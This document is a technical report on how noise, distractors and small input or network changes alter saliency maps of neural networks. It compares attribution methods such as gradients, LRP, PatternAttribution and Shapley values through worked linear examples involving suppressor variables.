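# Does noise or distracting input alter what neural networks appear to attend to? Evidence from visualisation studies

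## What a saliency map is and the ways noise can change it

A saliency map is a picture that scores each part of an input by its importance to a neural network's output. The best-studied maps come from image classifiers, networks that take a photograph and return a probability for each class on a fixed list ("dog", "bus", "tomato"). The map has the same height and width as the photograph, and brighter pixels have higher scores. A radiologist might use a map to check that a network's cancer diagnosis is based on the suspicious tissue. Since 2016, however, several research groups have changed such maps, sometimes beyond recognition, by adding noise or distracting content or by making small numerical changes to the input or the network. In many of these experiments, the network's predictions stayed the same.

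For the network, an image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the usual design. Each layer slides a set of small learned grids of weights over the output of the layer before it and replaces every negative result with zero, an operation known as a ReLU (rectified linear unit). Some layers then keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which is max pooling. The last layers combine what is left into one raw score per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

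$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $f_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps so that the network gives the correct class a high probability on the training images. Zeiler and Fergus used 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. After training, the weights stay fixed.

This report follows the common usage in which a network "attends to" whatever its map highlights, though the map may not show what the network relies on. Zeiler and Fergus found an early example when they slid a grey square over a photograph of a car and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Their visualisation of the most strongly activated feature picked out some text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

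### How the common methods compute a map

A procedure that computes importance scores is an attribution method. The simplest one produces a gradient map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to deep image classifiers. It takes the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel value,

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

and displays its absolute size (for a colour image, the largest of the three channels). A bright pixel is one where a very small change would move the logit a lot.

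Gradient times input multiplies each of these derivatives by the pixel's value, giving the score $x_i g_i$. In a linear model with no constant term, the scores add up to the output, so each score is exactly what its pixel contributed. A pixel whose value is zero scores zero, however large its weight.

Both methods depend on the slope at a single point, and the slope can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

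$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. In the version that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, use to introduce the idea, the output is the starting stock of "relevance". The procedure splits the relevance $R_k$ of each neuron $k$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

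$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$. The total relevance stays constant from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues note that this condition alone does not determine a unique map, because many other ways of splitting the relevance also satisfy it.

Deep Taylor decomposition, from Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, supplies a theory for choosing among them. It needs a root point $\tilde{x}$, a nearby input at which the function is zero; for a building detector this would ideally be the same photograph with the building blurred out. Each pixel's score is the gradient at the root point times the pixel's distance from it,

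$$R_i = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

and the "deep" version carries out this step separately at every neuron. Different root points yield different propagation rules. A root point of zero yields the LRP formula above, and Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, proved that in networks built from ReLUs and max pooling this rule gives the same map as gradient times input, provided that constant terms count as inputs.

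Zeiler and Fergus introduced DeConvNet, and *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation. Both methods send a value from a chosen neuron back to the pixels, and they differ from the gradient mainly at the ReLUs. Let $z$ be the number that entered a ReLU when the network processed the image, and $R$ the number that reaches the same ReLU on the way back. The gradient lets $R$ through if $z > 0$, DeConvNet lets it through if $R > 0$, and Guided Backpropagation requires both. Adding the condition $R > 0$ removes negative values and sharpens the picture, but the result is no longer a true gradient.

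### Noise and distractors

Suppose a network has to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones in phone photographs taken in front of a white kitchen wall. The redness of the fruit is the signal, the part of the input that varies with what the network has to predict. The camera sensor adds noise, a small random error at each pixel that is unrelated to the error at the next one. In some of the photographs, a low evening sun also reddens both the fruit and the wall. If ripe and unripe tomatoes are equally common in those photographs, the evening light is a distractor, which carries no information about ripeness but has structure because it shifts many pixels together.

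A network can correct for the red light in a way that it cannot correct for the grain. The wall reveals how red the light is, so the network can subtract the wall's redness from the tomato's. The wall pixels then affect the computation even though the wall alone reveals nothing about ripeness. Such an input is called a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, mention lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the target as possible suppressors in ordinary images, and they doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning in such cases. The wall gives no similar information about the grain on the tomato. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, point out that no choice of weights cancels independent Gaussian noise, and that only averaging over several measurements reduces it.

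The 2016 paper by Kindermans and colleagues puts the three parts into one equation:

$$x = a_t s_t + A_n s_n + \epsilon$$

The first term is the signal, where $s_t$ is the quantity to be predicted and $a_t$ is the direction in which it appears in the data. The second term contains the distractors, and the third contains the random noise. The paper calls the last two together the "noise component". This looser usage is common, so a paper about "noise" may well be about distractors. The task determines which term something belongs in; for example, the evening light is the signal for a network that predicts the time of day from the same kitchen photographs.

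### Five ways in which a map can change

Experiments on noise and saliency maps often produce similar figures, with a sensible map beside a degraded one. But the experiments differ in what the experimenter held fixed, and this determines what a degraded map is evidence of.

Noise or distractors in the training data can change the network itself. Even if the architecture and training labels stay the same, the weights, the probabilities and even the predicted labels may change. In a linear model, changing the direction of the distractor changes the direction of the best weights, even when the signal stays the same. A different map may therefore accurately reflect a different function. If the image being explained is also noisy, the difference may also come from the saliency method. Kindermans and colleagues added Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.8, to MNIST handwritten digits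 with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. For a network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons, the gradient map stayed fairly stable as the noise grew. The map from the basic LRP rule was crisp on clean digits but got worse with noise. Part of that crispness came from the black background, where an input of zero forces a score of zero, and noise makes those inputs nonzero.

Recoding the input leaves every prediction exactly as it was. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added a constant $m$ to all images and compensated in the first layer by replacing each neuron's constant term $b$ with $b - w^{\top}m$. The two changes cancel:

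$$w^{\top}(x + m) + b - w^{\top}m = w^{\top}x + b$$

The weights, activations, logits, probabilities and labels are then the same for each image and its recoded copy, and so is the gradient map. Only the pixel values and the first layer's constant terms differ. This changes gradient times input, because any pixel with a value of 0 must score zero. When MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, the black background is 0 and so scores zero. After a shift of −1, the background is −1 and the white strokes of the digit are 0, so the strokes score zero instead.

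Adding the same quantity to every logit also preserves the predictions, because the softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, and so do logits of 5 and 4. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that the added quantity may depend on the image. If $\tilde{f}_c(x) = f_c(x) + g(x)$ for every class $c$, then the probabilities, the label and the training loss stay the same for every input, while the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$. Since $g$ is arbitrary, so is the change in the map. The image is unchanged here, but someone has to build $g$ into the network. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) gives an example in which making all the logits depend strongly on one position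 of the last pooling layer radically altered the maps of Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based method. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Simonyan and colleagues had defined their gradient maps on the logits, and much of the later work did the same.

A slight perturbation of one image leaves the network alone, constant terms included. What else stays the same varies from study to study. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, limited how far any pixel could move and required only that the predicted label survive, so the probabilities were free to shift underneath it. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a stricter condition and searched for a perturbed image $x_{adv}$ that makes

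$$\|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|F(x_{adv}) - F(x)\|^2$$

small, where $h$ is the map, $h^t$ a target map of their choosing, $F$ the network's whole output and $\gamma$ a number that sets the balance between the two aims. They could give a photograph of a dog the map of a photograph of a cat, with a typical change in the output of around one thousandth. Such perturbations look like noise but are not noise in the sense defined above. An optimisation procedure computes them pixel by pixel for one image, and Ghorbani and colleagues used truly random changes only as a baseline for comparison. (Random noise can also serve to improve a map: SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image.)

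The remaining case is a visible distracting object in a test image. The object leaves the network's weights fixed but may change its output, so the experimenter has to measure that change or design the object to prevent it. Yang and Kim (2019) did both in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of places, with every object appearing in every kind of place, and trained a network to name the place. It was right on 94.0% of test images with the objects and 95.5% without them, so the objects did not help it. For a second test, they took a network trained on places with no pasted objects and adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it hardly changed the logits. In one example, the logits changed by 0.2 in total length, compared with an original length of 31.9. Because the dog had so little effect on the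 output, a map that highlights it would mislead a viewer about what drove the prediction.

### Three views of what a map should show

Whether any of these changes is a fault depends on what a map is meant to show. One view is that it should show the signal, so that a high score implies a statistical relation between that part of the input and what is being predicted. Haufe and colleagues defend this view, as does *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). The kitchen wall would then stay dark. Another view is that a map should show what the network computes, so the wall should light up if the network subtracts it. A third view is that a map should not change when the predictions do not. This idea underlies both the "implementation invariance" of Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires two networks with equal outputs for all inputs to have equal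 maps, and the "input invariance" that Kindermans and colleagues proposed after their recoding experiment. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists implementation invariance among the axioms of the field.

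## The view that a map should show the signal and not the distractor

The demand that a map show the signal and leave out the distractor comes from brain imaging. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages at several dozen electrodes on the scalp. Researchers train a linear classifier on these recordings, for example to tell whether a person is imagining moving the left or right hand, and then draw the classifier's weights on an outline of the head. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) called it a widespread misconception that the electrodes with large weights are the ones that pick up the relevant brain activity. They considered two kinds of user. A paralysed patient who communicates through a brain-computer interface needs accurate classification, regardless of which electrodes have large weights.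 A surgeon needs to know where a brain function originates, and could cut in the wrong place by relying on the weights.

Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first picks up the signal $s$ together with a strong distractor $d$, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the heartbeat:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equally large, although the second channel contains none of the signal. That channel is a suppressor variable, like the white wall in the tomato photographs. The example reappears almost unchanged in later work on neural networks, including *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025).

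### Two conditions on the weights

The same thing happens with any number of inputs and distractors. In their 2016 paper, Kindermans and colleagues start from their equation for signal, distractors and noise, $x = a_t s_t + A_n s_n + \epsilon$. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

$$w^\top x = (w^\top a_t)\,s_t + w^\top A_n s_n + w^\top \epsilon$$

The random noise averages to zero. Apart from that noise, the output equals $s_t$ for every possible state of the distractors only if

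$$w^\top a_t = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad w^\top A_n = 0.$$

The condition on $a_t$ preserves the signal's size, and infinitely many weight vectors satisfy it. The condition on $A_n$ cancels the distractors by restricting the choice to vectors perpendicular to every distractor direction. Since the gradient of a linear model is $w$, a gradient map shows a direction that the distractors helped to determine.

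In the heartbeat example, the signal direction is (1, 0) and the distractor direction is (1, 1). The conditions become $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 + w_2 = 0$, so the weights are again (1, −1). If $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 4 − 3 = 1. The gradient is (1, −1), so a map of its absolute size has two equally bright pixels. Gradient times input gives (4, −3). These scores add up to the output, as they should, but the 4 consists of one unit of signal and three units of heartbeat, and the −3 cancels the heartbeat. If the heartbeat rose to 30, the output would still be 1, but the scores would be (31, −30). A map of the signal alone would be (1, 0) in both cases.

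Kindermans and colleagues generalise this point in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*. Gradient times input multiplies the weights by the whole input, so each score is the sum of a signal part and a distractor part. The distractor parts cancel when the model adds up the scores to compute its output, but they remain in a map, which displays each score separately. The paper attributes the noisy look of maps from the basic LRP rule to these distractor parts.

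The distractor also determines the direction of the weights. Suppose the second channel picks up the heartbeat twice as strongly, so that $x_2 = 2d$ and the distractor direction changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The conditions are now $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 + 2w_2 = 0$, so the weights become (1, −½). The signal direction is unchanged, but the second pixel of the gradient map is half as bright as before. If the second channel picks up only a tenth of the heartbeat, its weight must be −10, and it dominates the map even though it contains no signal.

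Moving the signal has much less effect. If the distractor stays at (1, 1) and the signal appears in both channels, three times as strongly in the first, then $x_1 = 3s + d$ and $x_2 = s + d$. The weights become (½, −½), which is shorter than before but points the same way, so the two pixels are still equally bright. With one distractor and two channels, the gradient map depends on where the distractor lies and hardly at all on where the signal lies. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the weights alone are not enough to find the signal direction.

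Another example from the 2013 paper by Haufe and colleagues shows that a suppressor need not have a small or negative weight. Two classes differ in their average value on the first channel but not on the second, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The first channel alone correlates at 0.83 with the class and the second at 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the uninformative second channel a positive weight, twice that of the first.

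### Why unstructured noise is different

Independent noise at each input does not turn the weights in this way. Suppose there is no distractor, the signal has a variance of 1, and each input has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared error of a linear model is then

$$E\left(w^\top x - s\right)^2 = (w^\top a - 1)^2 + \sigma^2 \|w\|^2.$$

The noise enters only through the length of the weight vector. Any part of $w$ that is perpendicular to the signal direction adds to the second term without reducing the first, so the best weights lie along the signal:

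$$w = \frac{a}{\|a\|^2 + \sigma^2}$$

For a signal direction of (1, 0) and a noise variance of 1, the weights shrink from (1, 0) to (½, 0). Their direction doesn't change, so a gradient map would be correct. Statisticians often add the same penalty on the weights' length deliberately, to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

Most real data contain both distractors and noise. If the signal, the heartbeat and the noise at each of the two channels all have a variance of 1, the best weights are (0.4, −0.2). These are shorter than (1, −1) and point closer to the signal direction, because subtracting the second channel now also adds that channel's noise. How misleading a gradient map is therefore depends on the balance between distractors and noise. Kindermans and colleagues concluded from measurements on VGG-16, a large image classifier, that distractors largely determine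 its weights.

### Recovering the pattern from the filter

Haufe and colleagues gave the two directions separate names. The weights are the filter, which extracts the signal, and the direction in which the signal shows up in the data is the pattern. They proved that, for a linear model with output $\hat{s} = w^\top x$, the pattern follows from the filter and the data:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat{s})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

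Each input's score is its covariance with the model's output, up to a common factor. In the heartbeat example, the output is $s$. The first channel varies with $s$, while the second contains only the heartbeat, which is unrelated to $s$, so the pattern is (1, 0). The noisy version has weights of (0.4, −0.2), but the covariances are again 1 and 0.

A covariance is a property of many examples, so this calculation needs the data as well as the model. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and equally variable, and that the quantity to be predicted is their difference. The best weights are again (1, −1), and the input (4, 3) again gives 1. But both inputs are now informative, and the pattern is (½, −½). So if a map is to show the signal, two identical models given identical inputs can need different maps. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues criticise nearly all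 existing methods for examining the trained model while ignoring how its training data were distributed.

The 2013 paper supported the theory with a simulation in which the correct answer was known. Its 64 channels formed an eight-by-eight grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. The distractor made up 60% of the data and the signal only 10%; the rest was random noise. Haufe and colleagues trained three versions of a linear classifier on 100 such datasets. All three put large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal, consistently enough to be statistically significant.

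The weights of the plain classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. A penalty that forces many weights to zero raised this to 0.65, and a penalty on the length of the weight vector raised it to 0.76. The patterns computed from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99. A model with few nonzero weights may still need the suppressor to make good predictions, although researchers often prefer such models because they seem easier to interpret.

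Nobody knows the true pattern in a living brain, but a map can be checked against physics. Electrical activity from one small source spreads smoothly through the head, so a correct map of that source should have a particular smooth shape. Haufe and colleagues extracted five components of the alpha rhythm from a five-minute recording of a person resting with closed eyes. The patterns correlated between 0.96 and 0.98 with the voltages that a single source would produce, while the filters correlated between 0.27 and 0.56. This is only one recording, but the gap is wide and expected from the physics.

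The same authors point out two limits of the method. If the model extracts the signal badly, leftover noise in its output contaminates the pattern. And for a classifier fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with the target, which can be computed without training a classifier. A critic might therefore object that such a map describes the data but not what the model does with them.

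### What propagation rules assume about noise

Kindermans and colleagues (2016) applied this argument to neural networks using deep Taylor decomposition. That method scores a neuron's inputs by their distance from a root point, and choosing a root point amounts to guessing the distractor. Whatever remains after subtracting the distractor is treated as signal. Each propagation rule therefore contains an assumption about noise, whether or not its inventors intended one.

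The basic LRP rule, which the paper calls the z-rule, uses zero as its root point and so treats the entire input as signal, with no noise. The $w^2$-rule, which Montavon and colleagues had proposed for inputs without upper or lower limits, uses the nearest root point in the direction of the weights. It assumes that the signal lies along the gradient, and Kindermans and colleagues find the same assumption in gradient maps and DeConvNet. Their own a-rule applies the brain-imaging method to each neuron separately, learning the signal direction from data by regressing each of the neuron's inputs on its output.

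For the heartbeat input (4, 3), in which the true distractor part is (3, 3), the rules work out as follows:

| Rule | Treated as distractor | Treated as signal | Resulting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | (0, 0) | (4, 3) | (4, −3) |
| $w^2$-rule | (3.5, 3.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| a-rule | (3, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

All three sets of scores add up to the output of 1, so they all satisfy the requirement that relevance be conserved. Choosing between them requires knowledge of the data.

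The experiment with noisy MNIST digits tested these assumptions. Besides the gradient map and the z-rule map, Kindermans and colleagues computed maps from modified versions of the other two rules, called $w^+$ and $a^+$, which pass relevance only to inputs that are not zero. They had predicted that the z-rule map would degrade because the rule assumes noise-free data, and it did. Under the z-rule, a random error in a pixel is multiplied by the gradient and added directly to that pixel's score. The maps from the two modified rules degraded much less, and the gradient map was fairly stable but had considerable background noise throughout.

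The maps also differed in where they placed relevance. The $w^+$ map assigned positive scores to the whole image because the gradient was nonzero everywhere. The $a^+$ map concentrated on the centre, where the digits differ. For a four, both the gradient map and the $a^+$ map marked the open gap at the top and the area at the bottom. The authors considered this sensible, since ink in those places could turn the four into a nine or an eight. The z-rule map assigned relevance to the digit's strokes and almost none to the empty areas around them.

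The experiment is weak evidence. The authors called it preliminary, used one small network and judged the maps by eye. They do not report whether they trained a separate network for each noise level, which affects how to interpret the stable gradient map. In a fixed network of this kind, noise in the image can change the gradient of a logit only by switching hidden neurons on or off, so some stability would not be surprising. The noise was also Gaussian and unstructured, so the experiment did not test the theory's central claim about distractors.

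Stability also does not make a map correct. In the heartbeat example, the gradient is (1, −1) for every input, however strong the heartbeat, so the map is perfectly stable but always marks the wrong channel.

### The statistical association property

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* turned the idea into a criterion that researchers can test. It distinguishes the set of inputs that influence a model's output from the set of inputs that are statistically dependent on the target. In the heartbeat example, both channels belong to the former set and only $x_1$ belongs to the latter. The proposal is that a method may mark an input as important only if it depends on the target. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property:

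$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

Here $e_j$ is the score of input $x_j$, $y$ is the target, and the symbol on the right means "is not statistically independent of". The implication runs in one direction only, so a method may leave an informative input unmarked, and a method that never marked anything would satisfy the property trivially. Defenders of the property present it as a minimum requirement, not as a definition of a correct map.

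Their argument for this view is based on how people use maps. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A good model will subtract the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to sex. The same can happen with age when a disease depends on blood pressure, which normally rises with age.

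A high score for a protected attribute such as sex may mean that a hiring model exploits the attribute to rank candidates, or that it removes the attribute's influence from the other inputs so that its output no longer depends on it. An auditor would condemn the first model and might well approve the second, yet a map that marks suppressors could look the same for both. Haufe and colleagues extend the argument to people who use maps to generate scientific hypotheses or choose treatments, because changing a suppressor may change the model's output but has no effect on the disease. They contend that all these users assume the statistical association property without saying so.

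Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, trace the problem to the causal structure of the data. In their example, a patient has eaten breakfast before a test for diabetes, and the glucose reading follows the formula

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is random noise. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. But a reading of 125 is typical of a healthy patient after 100 units of carbohydrate and also of a diabetic patient who has eaten nothing. Once the reading is known, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because it offers another explanation for the high value.

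Statisticians call a variable with two separate causes, such as the glucose reading, a collider. Fixing its value creates an association between previously unrelated causes. A model that predicts diabetes from glucose and breakfast has to use this association, and a method that reports it will give breakfast a negative score. Someone who reads the map as a statement about diabetes would infer that a large breakfast protects against it. Definitions of a suppressor have partly contradicted one another since the 1940s. Martin and Haufe define it as a variable connected to the target through a collider, a definition that also covers suppressors that carry some information of their own.

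### Proofs for common methods

With a precise criterion, one can prove which methods violate it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, did so for a version of the two-channel example with random noise. The target $y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the inputs are

$$x_1 = y + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2.$$

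The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are Gaussian, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$. The input $x_2$ is independent of the target. The best possible classifier is linear, and its weights are

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that scales the weight vector to a length of 1. If the correlation is positive, a high value of $x_2$ suggests that the noise in $x_1$ is high too, so the classifier subtracts some of it. The weight $w_2$ is zero only if $c$ is zero.

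The gradient map consists of these weights, so it violates the property whenever the noise is correlated. Integrated gradients gives $x_2$ a score of $w_2(x_2 - x_2')$, which is nonzero unless the input equals the baseline. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour around one input, approximately recovers the same weights and so has the same fault. Counterfactual explanations give the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision. The shortest route to the decision boundary runs along the weight vector, so this change also involves the suppressor.

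The derivation for pixel flipping is worth following, because researchers use pixel flipping to grade other methods. They remove an input and measure how much worse the model performs, and they take a large loss as proof that the input was important. Wilming and colleagues remove an input by setting its weight to zero and measure performance by the average squared error. For any weights, this error is

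$$E(y - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)^2 = (1 - w_1)^2 + w_1^2 s_1^2 + w_2^2 s_2^2 + 2 w_1 w_2\, c\, s_1 s_2.$$

Setting $w_2$ to zero deletes the last two terms. The importance of $x_2$ is the resulting increase in the error:

$$e_2 = -w_2^2 s_2^2 - 2 w_1 w_2\, c\, s_1 s_2$$

Inserting the weights of the best classifier turns the first term into $-\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$ and the second into $+2\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$, so that

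$$e_2 = \alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2.$$

This is positive for every correlation other than zero. Removing the suppressor always makes the classifier worse, because the noise it cancelled returns to the output. In the heartbeat example, an output of 1 becomes an output of 4. A map that highlights the suppressor will therefore do well in a pixel-flipping test, so the test cannot detect that a method violates the statistical association property. The same is true of permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values among the examples instead of removing them.

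The pattern passes. The covariance between $x_2$ and the classifier's output is

$$w_1\, c\, s_1 s_2 + w_2 s_2^2 = \alpha\, c\, s_1 s_2 - \alpha\, c\, s_1 s_2 = 0.$$

Methods that average the output over all examples with the same value of $x_2$ also pass. As $x_2$ rises, the average of $x_1$ among those examples rises just enough to cancel the effect of the negative weight on $x_2$, so the average output is always zero. PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and colleagues developed from the a-rule, also passes in the linear case. Wilming and colleagues attribute these successes to the use of statistics from the training data. However, using such statistics does not guarantee success. A version of SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, accounts for the correlation between the inputs and still gives the suppressor a nonzero score.

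A model with two inputs is enough for a counterexample. If a method marks an irrelevant input in such a model, there is no guarantee that its marks always indicate relevance in a network with millions of weights. But the proofs do not show how often this happens in photographs, or how bright the suppressors would be. They also depend on exact independence, whereas Wilming and colleagues expect real suppressors to carry a little of the signal and concede that the correct score is then unclear. The statistical association property does not determine it, because it permits any score for an input with even a trace of signal.

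The statistical association property is also a poor guide when inputs are informative only in combination. For example, if the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coin tosses lands heads, each coin alone is independent of the target. A method with the property may therefore mark neither coin, although the two together determine the target completely. Photographs may come close to this case, since a dog can stand anywhere in the frame and the brightness of one fixed pixel reveals little without its neighbours. Martin and Haufe accept that scoring inputs one at a time is not enough, and propose using knowledge of what causes what in the data. For breakfast and glucose, a diagram with two arrows is enough, but it is much harder to see what the diagram would look like for the pixels of a photograph.

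## The view that a map should report what the network computes

In the heartbeat example, the trained model computes $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$. If the first channel stays at 4 and the second rises from 3 to 4, the output falls from 1 to 0. If the second electrode comes loose and records 0, the output jumps to 4. An engineer who saw only the signal map (1, 0) would not expect a loose second electrode to change the output. The weight of −1 is part of the model whether or not the second channel contains any signal, so a map that omits it misdescribes the function.

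Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, put this argument in causal terms. They distinguish the real properties of an object from the numbers the algorithm receives. A disease may cause a high blood reading, but inside the computer the reading causes the diagnosis. One can therefore work out how an input affects the output without knowing what causes what outside the computer, which helps in practice because nobody has a causal diagram for the pixels of a photograph. Ghorbani and colleagues use a related idea to defend gradient maps that change under tiny perturbations.

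An appendix to the 2016 paper by Kindermans and colleagues extends the argument to deep networks. In a network of ReLUs and max pooling, on any one image, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, and each pooling unit passes on one of its inputs. The remaining operations are multiplication and addition, so the network, though nonlinear overall, acts on that image as a linear function whose weights are the gradient. For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ acts as $x_1 - x_2$ on the input (4, 3), and gradient times input gives (4, −3). On the input (3, 4) the neuron outputs zero, and both scores are zero.

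Kindermans and colleagues conclude that gradient times input is a valid decomposition of the function the network computes. In this sense, (4, −3) correctly describes the arithmetic, although it is a poor guide to where the signal is.

The scores from the $w^2$-rule and the a-rule also add up to the output. Unlike those scores, each number in (4, −3) is the change in the output when that input goes from zero to its actual value. This makes zero the reference, and in a nonlinear network the change can also depend on which other inputs have already been set to their actual values.

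### Shapley values and the meaning of a missing input

Shapley values deal with the order of the inputs by averaging over all possible orders. They come from game theory, where they divide the earnings of a team among its members. Suppose that $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ would earn without the others. The members join one at a time, and each receives the increase in earnings at the moment of joining. Since this depends on who joined earlier, the Shapley value is the average over all orders:

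$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_R \left[v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of members, $R$ runs over the $M!$ possible orders, and $S_R$ is the group that joined before member $i$. The values always add up to the earnings of the whole team minus those of an empty one.

To apply this to a model, one treats the inputs as the members and the model's expected output as the earnings. But a trained model cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to decide what the output is when only some of the inputs are known. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare the two usual answers:

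$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

The interventional form on the left keeps the known inputs $x_S$ fixed and draws the missing ones, $X_{\bar S}$, from their overall distribution, as if the two groups were unrelated. The conditional form on the right draws the missing inputs only from cases whose known inputs match $x_S$. The two forms agree when the inputs are independent.

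In the heartbeat example the inputs are not independent. Let the signal $s$ and the heartbeat $d$ be independent Gaussian variables with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and take $s = 1$ and $d = 3$ as before, so that the input is (4, 3). The expected outputs are:

| Known inputs | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 = 4$ | 4 | 2 |
| $x_2 = 3$ | −3 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

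If only $x_1 = 4$ is known, the interventional form sets the second channel to its average, 0, and gives 4 − 0 = 4. In the conditional form, 4 is treated as the sum of two equally variable quantities, so the best guess is that each contributed 2, and the expected output is 4 − 2 = 2. If only $x_2 = 3$ is known, the interventional form gives 0 − 3 = −3. In the conditional form, a heartbeat of 3 means that the first channel also averages 3, so the expected output is 3 − 3 = 0.

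With two inputs there are only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two increases. The interventional values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(4 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 + 3) = 4, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(-3 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 4) = -3,$$

and the conditional values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 1.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 2) = -0.5.$$

For any linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and input averages $\mu_i$, the interventional values are $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. The averages here are zero, so the values equal gradient times input.

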